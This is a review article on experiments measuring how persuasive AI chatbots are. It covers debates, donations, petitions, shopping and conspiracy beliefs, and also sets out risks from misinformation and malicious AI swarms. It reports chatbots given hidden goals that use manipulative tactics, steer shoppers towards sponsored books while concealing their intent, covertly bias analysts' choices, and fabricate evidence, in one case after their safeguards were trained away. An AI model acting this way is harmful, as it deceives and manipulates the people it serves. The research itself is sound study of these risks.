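The selected laypeople came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed over three weeks to change opinions. The researchers invited roughly the best 10% to face the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by voting for those on which they expected to be most persuasive. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

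The incentives were far larger than in the earlier studies. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their success relative to the AI and averaged £8 to £10. Lack of effort therefore probably does not explain AI's lead.

A few people could be more persuasive than the AI even if the average person is not. The researchers estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved participants by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than the AI in those experiments. The estimation method pulls extreme results towards the group average, which reduces the risk of mistaking luck for skill but could also understate the effect of an unusually persuasive person. When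 the researchers removed that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average. Chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the position and among those who knew less about the issue.

#### Coaching by the winning AI

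In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned to learn from the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

The debaters changed how they argued. They wrote 19% more words in each message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Yet their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The figure before coaching is higher than the 4.6 in the table because the table's figure combines the AI's results from three experiments.)

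### Speed, length and the number of claims

The two sides differed most obviously in how much they wrote. In the first experiment, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

To test whether reply speed and message length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily so that its messages averaged about 51 words. It tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, though the true difference probably lies within about 1.7 points in either direction. The unrestricted AI beat the slowed-down version by 4.2 points.

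The researchers think the AI won by giving more information. The restrictions cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much.

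Claim density also predicted which groups of persuaders would do best. The researchers plotted each group's average effect on opinions against its average number of claims, with the number of claims on a logarithmic scale. A straight line through the points accounted for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89), compared with 75% when only accurate claims were counted. False claims may persuade people too, but mistakes by the automated fact-checker would also weaken the link with accurate claims.

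This is strong evidence that the AI's speed and length mattered, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the full-speed or the slowed-down version. It is weaker evidence that facts in particular mattered, because the restrictions changed the length of the replies, the waiting time and the number of claims together. A participant who waits a minute and a half for each short reply may lose interest, whatever the reply contains. A shorter reply leaves less room to explain a fact or answer an objection.

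The R-squared is also less impressive than it looks, because it is calculated from the averages of a small number of groups, which removes most of the differences between individual conversations. As in the British experiments of 2025, the number of claims was not randomly assigned.

The coached debaters' results don't fit the theory well. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about 3 claims in a conversation to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better. If claims explained the whole difference between the two versions of the AI, the same logarithmic relationship would predict that the slowed-down AI should have beaten the coached debaters by

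$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(12/4.6)}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

That is well outside the range the experiment allows. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but it suggests that either the debaters had another strength that made up for having fewer facts, or part of the 4.2 points came from length and speed. An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the length and speed of the replies and randomly varying how many facts they contain.

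#### Conditions that may have favoured AI

Typed conversation suits AI because it writes instantly. People speak much faster than they type, and they can also use tone of voice and facial expression when they speak. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in person, but they cite studies in which political videos persuaded only slightly more than text.

The chat software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had spent eight hours researching the issues therefore couldn't paste in a prepared paragraph. Speed and length seem to explain much of the AI's lead, so a campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might close some of the gap.

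The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, so they lacked the trust that a doctor has when writing to a patient, or a friend to a friend. Experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople might do better than the groups in the experiments. The participants were again paid survey-takers, and people who would not choose a long conversation may respond differently.

### Raising money for charity

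The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children. They then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The canvassers came from the same fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

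People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or almost 15p more each. The first version of the paper reported a smaller lead of 10.8 points, with the AI raising donations by 17.2 points over a control conversation and the canvassers by 6.4. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from those two figures. That ratio is very uncertain, and less reliable than the AI's lead in pence, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anything from almost zero to 12.8 points.

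Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so people the AI had persuaded may have rated it more highly for that reason.

Politeness is less likely to explain this result than it is to explain a shift in stated opinions, because donating cost the participants money. But the sum was only £1, which the researchers had provided, and canvassers normally ask for more. The experiment doesn't show whether the AI would also outperform human persuaders when donating is a financial sacrifice.

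### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded considerably.

About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and decided again how much to give. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of talking to the AI. They had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, and its results depend on who chose to return.

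Persuasion that fades within a week can still benefit a charity, which keeps any donation already made, but it does little for a campaign that talks to a voter ten months before an election. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations on the same subject sustain or strengthen the effect.

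## Experiments that measure what people do

People can agree with a chatbot and still do nothing, because they may forget or decide that acting isn't worth the trouble. They may also act without changing their minds, because they already agreed and nobody had asked them before. Stating an opinion also requires no sacrifice. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which compares donation appeals by AI and by humans, contrasts the "cheap talk" of expressing an attitude with giving away money or time.

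UCLA Anderson Review describes a vaccination study in which informational videos made virtually no difference to people who had been vaccinated the year before. Information seems to help people who have yet to decide, but not those who already intend to act and fail to follow through.

Experimenters can measure only fairly small acts, because talking people into serious harm would be unethical. Recent studies have measured whether people sign petitions, give up part of a bonus, invest bonus money or choose a particular product. Studies have also measured donations to charity, which AI raised more effectively than professional canvassers did.

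### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with British adults, one with 8,000 people in September 2025 and one with 9,950 in March 2026. Some people took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs.

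Participants rated their support for the petition and then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The models included GPT-4.1 and, in the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6. Each model was told to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

The researchers then asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who did had to enter their name and email address on the petition page, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it and click a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

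In the first experiment, the share of participants who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation than in the control group. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus after the conversation. When participants could redirect money they had raised to another charity, the share who chose not to was 11.3 percentage points higher. On a tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise more money, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer reliable once the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

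The second experiment used newer models, but the researchers also replaced two of the petitions and wrote new instructions, so its higher figure doesn't show how much better newer models are at persuasion. One instruction, to give facts about the issue, appeared in both experiments and raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second, so the new instructions can't explain the whole increase.

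The control group never discussed the petition, so the measured effect combines the chatbot's skill with the effect of simply hearing about the cause. A leaflet might have achieved part of it. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes a trial in which chatbots made vaccine-hesitant parents more likely to say they would immunise their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but standard written health materials worked just as well. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author.

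Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier petition experiments. The effects they found were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier experiments varied considerably.

### Opinions and signatures respond to different things

The petition experiments also tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The first experiment paired each of five models with three kinds of persuasive conversation, making 15 combinations. Across these combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

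These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so people who became more supportive may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise, because the first experiment has only 15 data points and the second only 8. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could lie between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first and between −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The experiments found no evidence of a link, but a moderate one could still exist.

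Randomly assigning the chatbot's instructions gives better evidence. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mix of other instructions. Yet the two had almost the same effect on signing, at about 12 and 13 points. The second experiment compared eight strategies directly.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Rise in signing, in percentage points |
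|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a promise | 20.6 |
| Emotion, identity, regret or the impact of signing (four separate strategies) | For example, have the person imagine regretting not having signed | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
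| Facts about the issue | Show with evidence that the cause is important and urgent | 16.2 |

Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions than for signing, with effects on opinions ranging from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

Participants' own reports fit this pattern. The chatbot versions that people said they had learned the most from also changed opinions the most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The amount people said they had learned did not predict signing.

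One explanation is that the changes in opinion and the additional signatures came from different people. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots changed opinions mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. Existing supporters don't need more evidence, but a request or a plan may get them to act. The researchers tested this pattern and concluded that it did not arise only because supporters had no room to move up the opinion scale.

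This limits what we can learn about behaviour from experiments on opinions. Filling a conversation with facts was the best way to change British opinions on policy, but a campaign that wants signatures from people who already agree may do better with another approach. Still, AI beat human persuaders both at changing opinions and at raising donations, so that ranking held for at least one kind of behaviour.

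### Manipulative tactics in policy, finance and health

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people acted, but not whether the chatbot persuaded them fairly. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. One group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another talked to a chatbot with the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

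In the policy experiments, the goal was to make participants support or oppose a policy. Afterwards, participants could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a £1 bonus on their plan, which could double or halve the bonus. In the health experiments, participants compared two food supplements, for example a sleeping aid that worked quickly but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

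The researchers measured how often the chatbot used any of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another AI model labelled each response in the policy conversations for these tactics. The researchers also measured how often people changed their beliefs or acted. People who began on the opposite side from the chatbot counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who began neutral or on the chatbot's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

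The table gives the share of each group that changed or acted, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
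| Finance: strengthened preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy topics, the chatbot used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, but the two versions influenced people about equally. Both had more influence than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the differences in donations could be due to chance.

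The chatbot told to manipulate did reliably better than the other one on three of the four belief measures in finance and health, but it had no reliable advantage on any action. Because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, nobody can tell whether heavier use of those tactics explains the advantage in finance and health.

Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked another group or cast doubt on institutions and the media. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is.

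The counts of tactics are approximate. The AI judge matched expert labels in about 95% of clear cases, but it agreed with human raters in only 57% of a set of difficult cases. The human raters also disagreed with experts, so part of the problem is that people don't agree on exactly what counts as, say, an appeal to guilt.

Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the chatbot's side, so some of the rise in signing follows automatically from more people having ended up on that side. The investment measure records whether people staked the bonus on their own plan, whichever fund they preferred, so the chatbot may have made people more confident in their plans without steering them all towards the fund it promoted.

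#### Weak results in health

In health, neither chatbot increased the share of people who took an action. The chatbot with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference.

The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to the information it was given on health. Participants did find the chatbot less helpful and more repetitive in the health experiment than in the others. The health cards were also unusually strong competition for the chatbot. They presented arguments as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, such as someone delighted to wake up with a clear head, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. The cards may therefore account for some of the difference between the health and finance results.

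#### Differences between countries

Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on policy and health, though they strengthened their beliefs less often. Results in the UK and the US were more similar, with no reliable difference in 7 of 12 comparisons.

These tests combined the chatbot groups with the group that read cards, so they show that people in India responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not whether AI was more or less persuasive there. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign or pay whichever group they were in. But the researchers reasonably conclude that results from Western participants may not apply elsewhere.

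### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Companies have an obvious reason to influence what people buy. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the advertisements were reportedly generating about $100 million in annualised revenue.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) used a chatbot to nudge people towards one of two novels by Haruki Murakami. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose.

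The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and the other four used a chatbot. Each chatbot user got one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
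|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page did so only slightly more often, so its advertising may have been weaker than what sellers pay for on real sites. The neutral chatbot is a better comparison, because it differed from the persuasive one only in its instructions. The persuasive chatbot's instructions raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points.

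The labels and warning did not reliably change people's choices, though the researchers tested them two weeks after the unlabelled version, with different participants.

Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its attempts to persuade. People who did notice usually identified the right books. The accuracy figures in the table are lower because anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Hiding the attempts made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still steered far more people than placement did.

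The chatbots rarely made up facts about the books. They praised sponsored books and wrote about 67 more words on each of them than on the alternatives. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. These last two techniques predicted that a shopper would choose a sponsored book more strongly than anything the chatbots did to promote the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the techniques at random, so a shopper's own reactions may have shaped both the chatbot's descriptions and the final choice.

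#### How much shoppers wanted the books

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five versions. The researchers argue that the chatbots really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money more often.

Another possible explanation is that participants had little at stake. Most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book that typically cost about seven, so they can't have cared very much which book they chose. They also gave up little by choosing a sponsored book. The chatbot's search tool found the five books that best matched a request and then marked one at random as sponsored, so the sponsored book usually suited the reader about as well as the others. It might be much harder for a chatbot to sell someone a clearly worse product.

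The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up. Among people who had used search, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

### How close these experiments come to real decisions

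The petitions were real, but signing one takes only a few minutes and leads to little more than some unwanted email. Google DeepMind used invented funds, supplements and campaign groups, and participants could not leave the browser window to check them. Someone choosing a real pension fund can read about it, ask a relative and wait a week. With more at stake, people would probably look harder for reasons to refuse. On the other hand, a single session is too short for people to develop the trust in a chatbot that might make its advice more powerful.

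A comparison with cards also can't show whether AI is more dangerous than a human salesperson or financial adviser with the same hidden goal. The effects in finance may be large partly because participants could ask questions about an unfamiliar subject, and a person could have answered those questions too.

As in the experiments on opinions, participants were paid to take part, so they gave the messages attention that a political campaign can't count on. The shopping experiment is more realistic in this respect, because shoppers already go to chatbots for advice. Salvi and colleagues cite figures of 30% to 45% for the share of American consumers who use generative AI to research and compare products.

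Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to help evaluate an advice programme for farmers. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods. Without their knowledge, a coin toss decided which method each AI agent would favour.

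The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agents had no influence. Analysts who had initially preferred the other method changed their minds in 60% of cases. Most participants used the agent's arguments in at least one written justification, but only 15% openly said the arguments came from the agent. Anthropic deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so ordinary use may have less effect.

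The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. With only 50 people, a gap of that size could be due to chance. By then the analysts had results to rely on, although the agents had already influenced the methods used to calculate them.

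## Misinformation: whether AI misleads as easily as it informs

The chatbots that steered shoppers rarely invented facts, but chatbots can also make false claims. AI could worsen misinformation by making falsehoods easier to produce or more convincing, and evidence for one effect doesn't establish the other. Millions of false articles do little harm if nobody reads them. A very convincing chatbot could mislead people without adding many new falsehoods to those in circulation.

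### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The first large test of whether AI makes claims more convincing, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), had a hopeful result. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

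The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end near 64. The effect was still present two months later and appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the editors investigate. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their criteria for including participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. The corrected dataset by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, released in September 2026, reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from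 2,190 to 2,044, but the 20% reduction in belief and its persistence remain. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so the errors probably don't threaten the conclusion.

Related experiments also found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts*, which had 1,297 participants, the effect persisted through most of the changes the researchers made to the conversation. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which had 955, it appeared even when people thought the AI was human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found the same effect for antisemitic theories, which are tied to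 a much older prejudice.

A model that argues against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of published rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the method on new theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 adults who suspected a conspiracy either talked to the chatbot, read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items or chatted about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot again reduced belief, although even the investigators still knew little about the events.

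### Talking people into them

In all of these experiments the model argued against the conspiracy theory, so they can't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both sides in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they told the model it could invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

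The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by further training, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Fall in belief when it argued against, in points | Share of false claims when it argued for the theory |
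|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it. Claude and Grok moved people slightly further towards the theory than away from it, while Gemini moved them further away than towards it. The researchers conclude that truth had no consistent advantage. The experiments had no control group, but in similar earlier studies, people who talked to an AI about something else barely changed their beliefs.

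Models that made more false claims weren't clearly more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was about half of Gemini's, yet Claude increased belief by more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the British finding that telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

Participants also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. The researchers point out that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them and the other contradicted them.

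Very large changes of mind were more common towards the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because participants started at about 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political affiliation and age made no reliable difference.

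#### How well corrections worked

Everyone who had talked to a misleading chatbot then learned that it might have used false information, and discussed its claims with a second chatbot that had the transcript of the first conversation. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction.

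In the first experiment, the correction reduced belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

These are nearly ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and included an admission that the source had been unreliable. Someone whom a chatbot misleads at home would rarely get any of this. The experiments also can't show how long an uncorrected false belief would last, because ethics required the researchers to correct everyone before they left.

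### What an instruction to be accurate changed

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote a theory by roughly two thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and did not reliably weaken its arguments against one. Two things account for the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't try, and often argued against it once it had begun to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory but had only about 64% of its earlier effect, or 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

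$$0.852 \times 7.6 + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.3$$

which is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but on this rough calculation slightly more than half of it came from weaker arguments.

The remaining 7.6 points are harder to prevent, because a model can still mislead people by cherry-picking true facts, which researchers call paltering. In the first two experiments, the misleading chatbots raised belief by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

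GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved as though it had received the accuracy instruction, although the researchers had permitted it to invent evidence. It promoted the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. People assigned to hear its case for a theory believed that theory 14.0 points less afterwards. Standard GPT-4o had complied 97% of the time.

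A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories. But a determined propagandist can still choose a more compliant model or, as in the first experiment, retrain one to remove its safeguards.

### What people would say in public

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

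Promoting the theory had much less effect on what people would post. The share who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points after a conversation with Claude or Grok and by about 4 after one with Gemini, but none of the increases was statistically reliable. Yet Claude and Grok had changed private beliefs at least as much when they argued for the theory as when they argued against it. The researchers suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

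If that caution carries over to real platforms, it would slow the spread of a false belief. But it would not protect someone who already holds the belief and may still refuse a vaccine without telling anyone.

### Whether cheap falsehoods find more readers

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that cheaper production changes little because supply never limited how much misinformation people read. More supply would increase that amount only if falsehoods were scarce or many people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find, and the paper finds no sign of either. The internet already holds a vast number of false posts that nobody notices. A small group of very active users reads most of the misinformation that gets read, and they differ from other users in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories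 are easy to find everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

Attention is also finite, so a new falsehood has to compete with everything else for the same minutes of someone's day.

The three give a similar answer to the fear that AI will make falsehoods look more professional. Forgers have had image-editing software for decades, and AI can help honest journalists too. Misinformation is such a small part of most people's reading that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh the extra reliable reading. Suppose someone reads 95 reliable articles and 5 misleading ones a month. If AI makes reliable articles 1% more popular, that person reads about one more a month. Misleading articles would have to become nearly 20% more popular to produce the same increase.

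Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that the large effects people predicted for the elections of 2024 did not happen.

Some evidence suggests that AI's ability to produce misinformation matters. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which falsehoods written by a GPT model fooled readers slightly more often than human-written ones. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) finds that on X, AI-generated misinformation spreads unusually well and comes disproportionately from smaller accounts. A person with few followers can apparently now make misinformation that spreads widely. But viral AI-generated misinformation may draw attention from other falsehoods without increasing the total people see.

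The argument about demand works better for posts and articles than for chatbots. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". A person who asks a chatbot about a rumour has already given the chatbot their attention and wants a true answer. Whether that person ends up misinformed depends mostly on how the chatbot behaves.

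Popular chatbots are fairly good at rejecting falsehoods when nobody has told them to mislead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Every chatbot rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

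Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the risk in Africa, where that evidence may not apply well.

### Fake crowds

If AI can make a false claim look popular, a propagandist may not need people to want falsehoods already. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts posted near-identical text, which helped platforms spot them, whereas a swarm could pass for unconnected people who happen to agree.

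The danger comes from a sensible habit. People treat agreement between independent sources as evidence. Suppose that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that each witness is twice as likely to report it if it is true. Every independent witness then doubles the odds, so five witnesses raise them from 1 to 1 to

$$2^5 = 32 \text{ to } 1$$

which is a probability of about 97%. If one operator runs all five accounts, they are worth one witness at most, and the probability should be no higher than 67%. A reader who can't see the connection becomes far too confident, even if none of the accounts has made a good argument.

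Swarms could also like and repeat each other's posts so that recommendation systems show those posts to more people. Because the accounts do the posting themselves, the public caution that Costello and colleagues found would not hold them back, but they would still need real people to pay attention.

Neuroscience News reports on experiments that compared exact repetition of a false message with many AI-written variations of it, which the researchers call AIPasta. The variations made the claim seem more widely believed, and they raised belief in election and pandemic conspiracies among Republicans more than repetition did. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Makes Lies Look Like the Truth—and Harder to Spot*, people mistook the variations for independent sources. Unlike exact repetition, the variations did not make people less willing to share the posts. The experiments tested prepared messages,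 not accounts that reply or adapt.

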